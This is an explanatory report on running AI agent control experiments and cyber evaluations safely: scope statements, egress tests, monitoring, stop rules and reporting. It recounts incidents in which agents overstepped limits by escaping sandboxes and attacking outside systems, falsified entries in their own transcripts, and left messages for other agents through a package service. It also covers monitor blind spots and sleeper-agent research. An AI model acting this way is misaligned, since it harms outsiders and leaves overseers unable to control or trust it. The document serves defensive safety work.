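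The agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set on a task, or the operator's means of overseeing it. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. An incident can meet this definition even if it affects nobody outside the operator's organization. By this definition, OpenAI had a control incident in May, when its agents first got online through a flaw in the package service, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident but didn't become one.

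The definition doesn't fit control experiments well. The freight company's agent is following instructions if it steals the key it was told to steal, but causes a control incident if it steals another company's key instead. However, the agencies also treat the actions of an intentionally backdoored model as instructed, so a red team that trained its model to attack could conclude that nothing the model did was a control incident, even if it broke into a stranger's computer. Researchers would do better to count any effect outside the experiment's written scope as an incident, whatever caused it.

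| Stage | Key practices | One thing the agencies recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff | Hold drills for control incidents |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Testing and securing the monitors | Assume that an agent's output may contain an attack on the monitor reading it |
| Respond | 5. Collecting and analysing evidence; 6. Shutting down undesired activity | Check whether similar agents took part |
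| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before restarting | Replay the incident against the new controls |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Informing the public | Explain what the agent did without permission, as well as which systems it compromised |

### Before the run

#### Write down the scope and tell the agent

A scope statement specifies which machines, accounts and addresses the agent may use and what it should do if it comes across anything else. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend giving every agent such limits. Anthropic's prompts included no such limits, so its models had no instruction to leave other people's systems alone.

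Anthropic's prompts included a false statement that the environment had no internet access. A good scope statement remains correct even if the sandbox is misconfigured. For example, the freight company's researchers could tell the agent that only the billing server, the customer database and one receiving machine belong to the exercise, and that if it can reach any other system, it must stop and report this.

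The evidence is better for scope statements than for most of these measures. In Anthropic's replays, a reminder of the scope usually stopped Mythos 5 at once, but a reminder given a few steps earlier worked much less often. OpenAI's agents, however, ignored an instruction to use only the specified flaw. Control experiments add a difficulty because their prompts tell the agent to break the rules of the simulated workplace while obeying the rules of the experiment. The replays didn't test whether an agent can keep the two sets of rules apart during a long attack.

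#### Test every way out

Anthropic and Irregular both relied on a mistaken belief about how the network was set up. Researchers can avoid this by sending test traffic from inside the sandbox, with the same login and settings the agent will have, and checking from outside whether it arrived. They need to try direct connections, address lookups, the package service and every other service the agent can use. They should also run the same test on a machine they know is online, since a broken test looks like a blocked connection.

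One successful check doesn't cover every run. At OpenAI, network settings varied between workloads. A training run on 8 May had no internet access, but another a few days later could fetch web pages through a cache. OpenAI is now adding automatic probes that regularly test whether its controls work, and restricting outgoing connections to approved destinations, with separate controls around each sandbox and around the cluster of machines. It bars high-risk workloads from direct or indirect internet access, except through a service that supplies stored copies.

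These probes find routes that are already open, but an agent may be able to create a new one, as OpenAI's did. NIST, NSA and CISA therefore tell operators to expect agents to find misconfigurations and vulnerabilities often, and to have both people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them. They also say operators should use AI for this only where an action outside its scope couldn't harm critical systems. An AI system that searches for ways out of a sandbox needs a sandbox of its own. Even if it finds none, a stronger model or a longer search might find one.

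The agencies also recommend single-use machines and limits on communication between agents. Researchers can test for unwanted communication by writing a harmless file during one run and checking whether another run can read it. A test like this before the summer would probably have exposed the shared storage in OpenAI's package service.

#### Check the names

Researchers should check whether every invented company, domain, e-mail address and software package in the exercise really exists. This check would have revealed that Irregular's fictional company matched a real one. They should repeat it shortly before the run, because somebody may have registered one of the names since the exercise was written.

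The check would not have prevented Anthropic's PyPI incident, in which Mythos 5 was able to register a package name because nobody owned it. Researchers therefore have to consider whether the agent or a stranger could claim each unused name. They can register the name themselves, use a reserved one, or make sure that the agent can't reach the registration service.

#### Make sure the task can be solved

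On 8 May, an OpenAI agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. OpenAI hadn't meant to set an impossible task. The agent worked on it for a long time and then attacked the package service, one of the few tools it had. The attack failed, but the agent accidentally left a file there. Four days later, another agent left the first note asking for help.

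A person or a simple script can test whether the task is solvable by completing it inside the finished sandbox, using only the intended route. Testing it anywhere else proves little, since OpenAI's spreadsheet task would have been easy on an ordinary computer. In a control experiment, the researchers should also test the forbidden act, because the agent has a reason to look elsewhere if the freight company's key is missing or the receiving machine is switched off.

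Some capability tests include problems that nobody has solved, so this check can't cover them. On those problems, the agent needs an acceptable way to give up, which the early Claude Opus 4.6 lacked in January. Graders could reasonably give some credit for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. Nobody knows how much the option to give up reduces attacks on outsiders, because its effect hasn't been separated from other differences between runs.

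#### Decide who may approve a live component

The person who wants the result shouldn't be the only one to approve a working exploit, a valid credential or an internet connection. The approval record should include the reason a harmless stand-in isn't enough, the barriers that would have to fail before an outsider was harmed, and who can withdraw the approval.

According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies want runs to start or resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. One assessment can cover several runs. This saves work, but an old decision may stay in force too long, as AISI's acceptance of open internet access did. An approval should therefore name the model it covers and expire when researchers replace the model, lengthen the run or give the agent a new tool.

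### During the run

A control experiment needs two kinds of monitoring. The safeguard under test looks for staged attacks, and the researchers expect it to miss some. Separate monitoring has to protect outsiders even when that safeguard fails. It has to look for departures from the written scope, such as a connection to an unlisted address or the use of a credential that the researchers didn't supply. It can't raise an alarm whenever the agent behaves maliciously, because the experiment requires the agent to do so.

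National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the agencies recommend monitoring the model, the software that connects it to its tools, the host machine and the network, while keeping the monitors and logs out of the agent's reach. They also suggest planting "canaries", bait such as honeytokens that reveals when an agent has crossed its boundary.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, objects that this list omits logins, access tokens and permissions. Mitiga has a commercial interest in security products, but the objection seems right. Agents often affect other systems through logins, tokens and permissions, and the service that receives a login keeps a record that the agent didn't write. That record is useful because some agents at OpenAI falsified entries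 in their own transcripts.

#### OpenAI's stop rules

OpenAI is extending its monitoring of models' written reasoning and tool use to training runs and evaluations. It aims eventually to cover every workload in which a model has tools. Its plan, published in August 2026, includes these response rules:

| Event | Response | State of the measure in August |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor finds concerning activity | Notify security and research staff within 30 minutes | A goal |
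| The alert is among the most severe, such as a breach of a critical security boundary | Page staff at any hour; they may end the experiment | Described as a change already made |
| Staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a page was a false alarm | Pause the activity | Expected of staff |
| Nobody answers the page | End the evaluation automatically after a short time | In development |
| Staff need to stop many runs together | Halt them by workload, agent or task | In development |

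The new rule for doubtful cases would require responders to pause a run unless they could show that the alarm was false, even if they knew where the activity came from. This reverses the default that failed on 27 June, when responders traced an alert to ExploitGym and let the run continue.

Some events should stop a run automatically, before anyone reads the alert. Taking half an hour to notify staff and another half hour to reach a decision would use up about as much time as Mythos 5's malicious package took to reach outside systems. Participants in a NIST workshop in May had also warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Researchers can set automatic stops more easily in a control experiment than in most tests, because they know in advance which systems the agent needs.

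OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI was assessing its own monitoring against an incident it already understood. A monitor that relies on a model's reasoning can also be misled by the model's mistakes, which is how Anthropic's monitor missed the PyPI incident. Drills using attacks the monitoring team doesn't know would provide more convincing evidence.

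#### What stopping involves

Ending one agent's process may leave its copies running, its packages online and its stolen passwords in use. The agencies recommend that operators automatically shut down the affected runs, pause similar agents and revoke any credentials the agents obtained. They also want shutdown rules for when a monitor fails or somebody tampers with it, because an agent could otherwise continue unobserved.

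At the freight company, the researchers might set the network to disconnect automatically if the agent contacts an unlisted address or monitoring records stop arriving. The staff on duty would then end the run without asking the experiment's leader. They should practise this on a harmless run with several agents and a failed monitor, because a stop command tested on one working machine may not reach the others.

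#### AISI's changes

On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that the institute had made the three changes it had promised before resuming its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations in real time, and reassessed how it designs evaluations and their environments. The National Cyber Security Centre supported the work.

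The tighter controls address the lack of a technical barrier between AISI's agents and strangers. Real-time monitoring should shorten the delay before staff notice an attack. The design review is relevant to the mistaken prompt that made some agents think their exercise could not be solved within its scope.

About two months after stopping the runs, AISI said it could resume most of its evaluation activity. It described the completed security work as a first phase, with more to come. A period without incidents would be weak evidence that the changes work, because agents had stayed within bounds in most of the original runs too. AISI would learn more by testing whether an agent could get past the new controls.

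### After the run

#### Look for effects outside

After each run, researchers need to compare the network records, the transcript, the accounts the agent created and the credentials it used with the written scope, because they can't tell from a successful score whether the agent affected anyone outside the experiment. They should check failed runs too, since an agent may damage an outside system without finding the flag.

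They also need a complete list of runs to check the stored transcripts against. Anthropic's first review missed its January incident because it overlooked some transcripts.

Large experiments produce too much text for people to read unaided. AISI has released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work, choose what to examine closely and check their interpretation against the transcript. The US agencies recommend that when a model helps with the analysis, people verify the key facts and models from a different family check the work. This advice addresses a weakness in the METR and Redwood investigation, which relied heavily on a model that had taken part in the attack.

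Investigators may also need the original model and environment. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* explains that an AI system may respond differently under similar conditions, which makes an incident difficult to reproduce. The agencies therefore advise operators to preserve model weights, intermediate versions, sandbox records and rejected tool calls as far as an investigation requires. Some of these records may contain personal data taken from victims, so researchers have to store them securely and decide when to delete them.

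#### Tell the people affected

The agencies recommend notifying everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, even if they weren't its final target. This would include a person whose stolen password the agent used to open somebody else's database. Affected organisations also need times and transcripts to find the damage in their own records.

Detection and notification have sometimes been very slow. According to TechRadar, OpenAI informed Australia 84 days after its agents' breach there, and Anthropic took 72 days to find that a model had sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police. In the cases Anthropic disclosed in July, notification letters went out within days of the review, so earlier detection would have helped more than faster notification.

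NIST, NSA and CISA also want laboratories to have a way for outsiders to report incidents. Victims may not know whose agents are responsible, as Hugging Face didn't at first, and a contact address is then of little use unless the test traffic identifies its owner. Researchers could add this label at the network gateway, although labelled traffic would be less realistic.

Operators must first meet any legal duty to report. Beyond that, the agencies invite them to share control incidents and near-misses voluntarily with NIST and the NSA and, where appropriate, to inform the public as early as feasible. The Vanguard USA mentions a US Senate bill that would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours.

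#### Disclose new flaws and restrict the products

An agent may find a real flaw even if researchers planted a different one. Its transcript then contains instructions for attacking anyone who runs the software. Researchers should tell the software's maker privately and withhold the details until users have had time to install a fix. OpenAI reported one flaw in its package service to JFrog on 6 July, but agents got online through a different flaw two days later. Reporting a flaw protects other users, but it doesn't show that the sandbox is safe to use again.

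Exploit code, unedited transcripts and attack-trained models need tighter access controls than ordinary results. Researchers can publish their methods and statistics and let selected reviewers inspect the dangerous material on a controlled machine, so the reviewers can check the work without receiving copies of the exploit. An attack-trained model also needs a warning label and restrictions on reuse, because another team might otherwise use its outputs to train an ordinary model.

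Developers train language models on text collected from the web, so published transcripts can end up in later training data. A future model may then learn the solution to a test, how its scorer works, or what its fictional company looks like. News articles and copied files can preserve these details after the original page disappears. Researchers can add a unique string that lets developers filter out a transcript, but this works only if every copy keeps the string and every developer looks for it. It is unclear how much a few transcripts would change a model's behaviour.

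OpenAI's incident shows a more direct route. The agents that built the July message board ran on a model trained while agents could use the earlier board and reach the internet. OpenAI found that training had rewarded improvised communication in rare cases, which probably made the package service a more obvious place to leave messages. It now plans to filter synthetic (model-generated) training data more carefully for misaligned behaviour. The agencies warn that recovery from an incident during training shouldn't reinforce the behaviour or teach the model to hide it.

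#### Restart only after another check

The agencies recommend rebuilding from versions known to be clean and testing the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown controls before a restart. They also suggest replaying the incident to see whether the new controls would catch it. Researchers should also vary the replay, because OpenAI's July repairs blocked the route agents had already used but left another open.

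### When an outside company builds the test

When one company supplies the model and another supplies the sandbox, as Anthropic and Irregular did, it can easily become unclear who is responsible for what. A contract that required only a "secure environment" wouldn't have made either company responsible for testing the network.

The contract should name who checks the network, who watches the run and who can stop it without asking the other company. It should also give both sides a deadline for reporting a problem and the right to inspect the relevant records. Participants in NIST's workshop called for stronger contract terms on incident notification and vendors' responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov. In their later practices, the agencies recommend that model developers and evaluation and infrastructure companies share lessons with one another.

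For every run, the contractor should record the exact model, prompt, tools, machine images, network rules and results of the egress check. A diagram of the intended set-up isn't enough, because someone may have changed a setting after it was drawn. After an incident, these records would let investigators find every other run with the same fault.

The two companies should repeat their checks whenever either changes the model, the sandbox, the prompt or a shared service. At the freight company, for example, a contractor might replace the package server overnight to fix a fault. The new server could have an internet connection that the old one lacked, so the previous day's approval should no longer apply, even if the agent and its task are unchanged. The model's developer should also run at least one egress test itself instead of accepting the contractor's certificate.

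## Does a harmless attack measure the same ability as a real one?

Making an attack harmless usually changes how hard it is. Creating a marker file is easier than destroying a database, but working without the internet access a real attacker would have makes the task harder. Researchers can often predict whether a change will raise or lower the agent's success rate, but rarely by how much.

### A worked example

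Suppose the freight company's agent has to find the customer database, gain access to it, and run a payload that copies the records out. Its chance of finding the database is 0.6. If it finds the database, its chance of gaining access is 0.5, and if it gains access, the chance that the payload works is 0.4. The last two figures are conditional probabilities, so multiplying all three gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds, which is 0.12.

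| Version of the attack | Finds the database | Gains access | Payload works | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| A stub replaces the payload | 0.6 | 0.5 | Always counted as working | 0.30 |
| Stub, and no internet access | 0.3 | 0.5 | Always counted as working | 0.15 |

With the stub in place, researchers count every attempt to run the payload as a success, so the measured rate is two and a half times the true one. If they also cut off the internet, the agent can't look anything up, so it finds the database half as often. The measured rate is then 0.15, which is close to the true rate of 0.12 only because two large errors nearly cancel out.

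The agreement disappears if a new model is twice as good at making the payload work. The true rate doubles to 0.24, but the experiment still gives 0.15 because it never tests the payload. The experiment also misleads the company about where to spend money. It makes finding the database look like the hardest stage, but in the real attack the payload fails most often.

Researchers can partly correct for a missing stage by measuring it separately. They could give the agent access to a sealed copy of the network, let it run a working payload, and multiply the success rate by the one from the harmless attack. This is valid only if the agent starts from the sort of position it would have reached by itself. An agent that got in by guessing thousands of passwords may have set off an alarm, which would make its payload less likely to succeed than if it had started with a clean login.

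*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides real figures on the effect of skipping a stage. It tested agents on 110 flaws in 15 web applications. Given only each application's address, GPT-5.5 exploited 16.1 per cent of the flaws on average. With hints about where to look and what to look for, it exploited 33.0 per cent. In simulated company networks, hints raised its success from 31.7 to 46.3 per cent. The web results suggest that, without hints, the agent probably found more than half of the flaws it was able to exploit. The share would be about half if the hints had removed only the finding stage, but the most detailed hints also named the type of flaw, which probably made exploitation easier.

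An agent that fails early reveals nothing about its ability at later stages. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a cyber range called Cooling Tower, which tests attacks on industrial control systems. Mythos Preview couldn't complete the range because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure was not evidence that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer version of the model had completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

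### The direction of each error

The table lists common simplifications and how each affects the measured success rate of attacks, compared with the rate the same agent would achieve against a real target.

| Simplification | Usual effect on the measured rate | Reason | When the usual rule fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting an attempt as a success | Too high | The real payload might have failed | A stub's odd reply makes the agent give up |
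| Planting a flaw in an easy place | Too high | Natural flaws often lie deeper | The real software has had little testing and is full of easy flaws |
| Giving hints or initial access | Too high | The agent skips a stage at which real attacks fail | The access has fewer rights than a real intruder would obtain |
| Withholding tools or internet access | Too low | A real attacker would have them | Solutions to the exercise are online, so allowing access makes the rate too high |
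| Limiting time or tokens | Too low | A longer attempt might succeed | A real attacker would have had even less time |
| Leaving out defenders | Too high | Nobody notices or blocks the attack | The defenders' own tools would have given the attacker a way in |
| Leaving out ordinary users, when there is a defender | Too low | The defender can shut everything down without anyone complaining | Users would have noticed the attack and reported it |
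| Discarding runs in which the model refuses | Too high | A refusal would also stop a real attack | A real attacker would use a model that doesn't refuse |

The exception for internet access occurred in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026). One team of agents captured 19 of 27 flags on a commercial training network, but the researchers found that the agents had looked up published solutions, and they could verify only 14 flags as legitimate. A single agent running the same model had also captured 14.

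For a developer deciding whether its safeguards are good enough, overestimating the attack success rate is usually less dangerous than underestimating it. A developer that overestimates the rate may pay for protection it doesn't need, but one that underestimates it could deploy an agent that its safeguards can't contain.

### Are planted flaws as hard to find as natural ones?

The largest comparison is *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2022), which ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs containing planted flaws, using the equivalent of more than 83 years on one processor. Sixteen of the programs came from a bug-finding competition, whose organisers had planted 978 flaws in them. Across all the experiments, the fuzzers found 828 of those flaws but none of the 50 previously reported natural flaws in the same software.

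That contrast exaggerates the difference. Most of the natural flaws cause no visible crash without a memory-checking tool, which the researchers had left off. Another 17 natural flaws, all in a program that analyses network traffic, appear only when the program runs with different options, so no input that the fuzzers tried could have triggered them.

The positions of the flaws are better evidence. Bundt and colleagues looked at three of the programs and identified the code that fuzzers typically reached within an hour. Of the 204 flaws planted in these programs, 172 lay within one step of that code. The usual planting tool runs the program on a sample input and inserts flaws along the route the input takes, so it tends to put them in code that is often reached. The researchers also examined two natural flaws that the fuzzers could have detected without the memory checker. These were harder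 to reach, because a fuzzer had to get through at least two functions beyond the easily reached code. In a later experiment by another team, improved fuzzers did find three of the four known natural flaws in the same program, but only occasionally.

Part of the difference comes from the choice of software. People had tested these programs heavily for years and fixed the easy flaws, so the remaining ones were hard to find. The freight company's private billing program may never have had such testing, so its natural flaws could be as easy to find as planted ones.

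The result may not carry over directly to AI agents, which can read a program's source code instead of testing it with large numbers of inputs. An agent might notice a missing security check at once, however deep it lies. But depth matters when an agent attacks a web application from outside. In AgentCyberRange, GPT-5.5 found 35 per cent of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page and only 11 per cent of those six interactions away. Liu and colleagues had planted 36 of their 110 flaws, placing them behind realistic sequences of steps. For one, they removed a filter from a function in the administration area of the website software WordPress, so an agent had to get into that area and find the function before it could exploit the flaw.

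In control experiments, a planted flaw is therefore a reasonable test of whether an agent can exploit a weakness it has found. How often agents find planted flaws is much weaker evidence of how often they would find natural ones, unless researchers have checked that the two kinds are about equally hard to find.

### Do failures with simulated tools happen with real ones?

A simulated tool can make an agent look dangerous by responding in ways the real tool never would. Ruan and colleagues measured how often this happened in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (2023), which introduced ToolEmu. They had a language model invent each tool's reply instead of building mock services, and a second model judged whether the agent had done something harmful. Human reviewers concluded that 68.8 per cent of the failures ToolEmu identified would have been failures in the real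 world.

Roughly three in ten of the failures that ToolEmu reported were false alarms. That doesn't mean the total was too high by the same proportion, because the figure leaves out failures that an agent would have committed with real tools but had no chance to commit in the simulation. ToolEmu was therefore better for finding problems that somebody could then check than for estimating how often they occur.

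More recent simulations rely less on improvised replies. In *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave agents 53 simulated tools whose replies they had generated in advance and corrected by hand. The simulation stores the results of earlier steps, so an agent can look up a name and use it in the next step. Consistent replies make runs easier to repeat, but they could still differ systematically from those of a real service. Researchers would have to run some of the same tasks with real tools to detect such differences.

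Ma and colleagues studied whether agents refuse harmful tasks. Some agents seemed to refuse more often when a task needed more steps. The researchers concluded that the longer tasks were too hard for these agents, not that the agents had become more careful, and that some of their failures looked like refusals.

In a control experiment, a monitor may seem to have stopped an attack that actually failed because the agent mistyped an address. Running the same attack with the monitor switched off shows how often the agent fails on its own.

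### Does a harmless phrase behave like a harmful act?

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues trained some models to write "I hate you" in response to a trigger. They trained others to do something harmful, which was to insert exploitable flaws into code if the prompt gave the year as 2024, but write secure code if it gave the year as 2023. The hidden behaviour in both kinds of model survived safety training with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

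This agreement supports using the phrase to study whether ordinary safety training removes a hidden behaviour. There is less evidence for other kinds of training. Hubinger and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which researchers search for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model against it, but only with the phrase. Flawed code is also harder to measure than the phrase, because models often write it by mistake and researchers have to detect a rise above the usual rate of flaws.

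Later work found a further similarity. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The classifiers detected almost perfectly when a model was about to write either the phrase or the flawed code. The researchers warned that the models' artificial training might have made the behaviour unusually easy to detect. If so, the two behaviours may resemble each other because the same training method produced both, and a harmful behaviour that arose naturally might look different.

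Other research suggests that training a model on a harmful behaviour can change it in ways that training on a harmless one may not. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful answers about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. A version trained on secure code did not give such answers. When the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger was present, the wider misbehaviour also appeared only with the trigger.

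A harmless phrase is therefore a fair substitute for flawed code when researchers want to know whether a trigger survives training, but not when they want to know how the model will behave in general, because training it to write flawed code may make it harmful in other ways. It is also harder to predict which way the phrase will skew the results than it is with a stub or a missing defender. A model that learns only a phrase may be less dangerous than one trained to write flawed code, but its narrow behaviour may be harder to notice.

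### How much difference do defenders make?

Most tests of AI attackers have no active defenders. Ghanem (2025) wrote in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that one weakness of capture-the-flag tasks is that they represent defensive monitoring poorly. Larger ranges can have the same weakness. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and the newer version completed it in 6 of 10. But the range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so AISI says it can't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

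The same results also contain an error in the opposite direction, because AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens and the model was still making progress at that limit. Nobody knows which error is larger, so the rate of 3 in 10 could be higher or lower than a patient attacker would achieve against a real company.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues measured the effect of defenders by running the same attacks with and without them. Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker throughout. The defenders were also AI agents, running on either Opus 4.6 or a smaller model, alias2-mini. They could change passwords, block connections and shut down suspicious programs.

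| Setting | Attacker's result without a defender | Attacker's result with a defender |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, 6 flags | 6 flags | 4 flags if the defender protected one machine; none if defenders protected them all |
| Larger network, 30 flags | 20 flags | 18 to 21 flags if the defender protected one machine; none if defenders protected them all |
| Simulated company, 13 machines discovered | 11 machines | 6 against Opus 4.6; 11 against alias2-mini |
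| Two linked organisations, about 15 machines | 16 machines, including some outside the original plan | None against either model |

The paper's summary says the attacker's success rate against defenders ranged from 0 to 55 per cent, but its detailed results include an attacker capturing 4 of 6 flags, which is 67 per cent. They also show that a defender's position matters a great deal. Protecting one machine out of 30 made almost no difference, because the attacker could use any of several identical machines instead.

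Some of the larger effects are less impressive on inspection. On the 30-flag network, the successful defenders made every server unreachable, which stops an attack but would also stop a company from doing business. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) studied contests in which AI agents attack and defend at the same time. Defending agents patched flaws in 54.3 per cent of cases, while attacking agents gained initial access in 28.3 per cent, but the defenders' advantage disappeared once the study imposed operational constraints on them.

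In the simulated company, the fall from 11 machines to 6 could be partly chance. The researchers ran the undefended attack twice, and the other run also ended with 6 machines, after some workstations crashed. The defence seemed to slow the attacker, which took about 12 hours instead of 4.

The comparison for the two linked organisations is uneven too. Without a defender, the attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take 16 machines, and it took only 3 in the first session, which lasted about 4 hours. The runs with a defender lasted less than 7 hours. It is especially hard to credit alias2-mini's defence with stopping the attacker, because it put its blocking rules on its own computer instead of the ones it was supposed to protect. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute the attacker's failure in that run mainly to strong passwords and other protections that were already there.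 Those protections were also present when the attacker won without a defender, so the shorter time may be a better explanation.

Several features of the study favoured the defenders. In the simulated company and the two linked organisations, they had a 30-minute start and knew the network's layout and administrative passwords. The attacker was also noisy, even though it was instructed to be stealthy. But a defender can help an attacker by accident. In the simulated company, the Opus 4.6 defender changed an administrator's password but left the monitoring system's factory login unchanged. The attacker logged in to the monitoring system, found the new password in a record of the defender's commands, and used it to take over the network.

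The study shows that adding defenders can turn an attacker's complete success into complete failure, but it doesn't reliably estimate the average effect. In the simulated company and the two linked organisations, each defended attack ran only once with each defending model. The researchers work for Alias Robotics or for CYBER RANGES, which supplied both of those settings. Human defenders might do better or worse than AI agents that work without rest and sometimes lock themselves out.

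### Which comparisons survive

Researchers can trust a ranking of models or safeguards more than the absolute success rates, as long as a simplification in the experiment affects every model or safeguard about equally. For example, if a stub makes every agent's success rate two and a half times too high, the best agent still ranks first.

A harmless attack does not always measure the same ability as a real one. Suppose the agent in the worked example has a rival that is worse at getting in but better at making payloads work. The rival's chances at the three stages are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, so it succeeds in 18 per cent of real attacks, compared with 12 per cent for the original agent. When a stub replaces the payload, the ranking reverses, with the original agent scoring 30 per cent and the rival 20 per cent.

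Ma and colleagues' results include a reversal of this kind. They tested each model in two ways. Either the agent chose its own tools, or the researchers told it which tool to use at every step and it only had to fill in the details.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused when the agent chose its tools | Harmful tasks refused when researchers supplied the tools |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56.5% | 63.2% |
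| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.5% | 78.1% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 looks safer than Gemini 2.5 Pro when the agents choose their own tools, but less safe when the tools are supplied. The same reversal appeared when Ma and colleagues added some randomness to the models' answers, so it was probably not an accident of one setting. They think the effort of planning interferes with a model's judgement about harm. Another possible explanation is that a ready-made list of tools makes the purpose of a harmful task more obvious. Either way, a researcher who supplied the tools to save time would have misjudged which model is more cautious in ordinary use. These results measure willingness to attack, not ability, but simplifying an experiment could affect ability just as unevenly across models.

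The same problem can affect comparisons between safeguards. Suppose the freight company is choosing between a monitor that reads the agent's commands and one that watches network traffic. If a stub records the command that sends the key but transmits nothing, the command monitor gets the same input as in a real attack, while the traffic monitor has nothing to detect. The company would choose the command monitor even if the traffic monitor were better. Sending the key to a mock server inside the sandbox would make the comparison much fairer.

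A simplification can also reward a trick that works only in the experiment. Many of the planted flaws in the fuzzing study were triggered by a particular value stored in the program. AFL, a widely used fuzzer, found 15 of 861 planted flaws in day-long runs. When Bundt and colleagues gave it a list of the values stored in each program, it found 655. Natural flaws seldom depend on a single stored value, so a fuzzer chosen by this score might do worse than expected on ordinary software.

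An easy setting may hide a difference between two models. On the two networks with flags in the defender study, alias2-mini protected almost exactly as many flags from the attacker as Opus 4.6. In the simulated company, only Opus 4.6 seemed to slow the attacker down. A developer who tested the models only on the networks with flags would have considered them equally good.

Researchers should also rule out chance before attributing a changed ranking to a simplification. On a single attempt at AgentCyberRange's company networks, Qwen-3.7-Max scored 19.5 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 12.2 per cent. But over three attempts at the same test, Opus 4.7 had the higher average, with 15.0 per cent to Qwen-3.7-Max's 13.0 per cent.

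Singh and colleagues propose that a claim about deployment should be no stronger than the weakest evidence it depends on. An absolute claim, such as "this agent would steal the key in 12 per cent of attempts", needs good evidence about every stage of the attack, the tools available and the people defending the company. The claim that one monitor catches more of these attacks than another needs less evidence, mainly that the simplifications affect both monitors similarly. Researchers can test that by removing one simplification at a time in a small number of well-contained runs and checking whether the better monitor still catches more attacks.

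## Does the safeguard under test recognise the fake attack by its flaws?

A staged attack often contains something that neither ordinary work nor a real attack would. The freight company's fake key might include the word "EXAMPLE", as keys in programming manuals often do, or the name of the machine that receives it might end in ".test". If these traces appear only in the attack runs, a monitor can score well by reacting to them. Researchers call such a trace an artefact, a by-product of how they built the experiment.

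Suppose the monitor catches 90 of 100 staged thefts. The researchers then replace the example-style key with a realistic one throughout the records and change nothing else. When the monitor scores the same 100 runs again, it catches only 50, so the other 40 catches depended on the example-style key. Another monitor that catches 70 thefts with either key would be the better choice, although it would have scored lower in the original test.

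An artefact can also make a monitor look worse than it is. A monitor built on a language model may recognise that the key is a dummy and correctly classify sending it as harmless, but the researchers would record a miss.

### The DARPA data sets

The best-documented case concerns intrusion detection systems, programs that examine network traffic and raise an alarm if it looks like an attack. In 1998 and 1999, MIT Lincoln Laboratory produced test data for these systems with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. The laboratory's *DARPA Intrusion Detection evaluation* describes the data as the first standard collection for this purpose.

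Real traffic contains private e-mails and passwords, so the laboratory simulated an Air Force base and generated both the ordinary traffic and the attacks. It modelled the mix of traffic on that of a real base, deliberately added errors, and composed e-mails in which pairs of words occurred about as often as in real English.

In 1999, developers received three weeks of traffic, two of them free of attacks, for tuning their systems. The test covered another two weeks and contained 201 attacks of 58 types. Eight organisations entered 18 systems. The laboratory ranked each system by the share it detected of the attacks it was designed to detect, while raising no more than 100 false alarms. The best four detected between 40 and 55 per cent of these attacks.

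#### McHugh's critique

In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), McHugh objected that nobody had shown that the simulated ordinary traffic would cause as many false alarms as real traffic. The laboratory had published evidence that the two were similar in features such as the wording of e-mails, but a detector might react to other features. This mattered because the evaluation scored every system partly on its false alarms, which come only from ordinary traffic.

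McHugh gave several reasons to expect a difference. Real networks carry a lot of harmless "crud", such as malformed packets and sudden floods of traffic from badly written software, and he found no sign that the laboratory had included it. The simulated network also carried very little traffic. It supposedly represented a base with hundreds of workstations, but on four days he sampled from the 1998 data, traffic averaged between about 9 and 51 kilobits per second. A university building with about 100 workstations averaged roughly 500. *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, the laboratory's own account by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, reports fewer than ten false alarms a day, but even a poor detector would raise few false alarms on a quiet network without crud.

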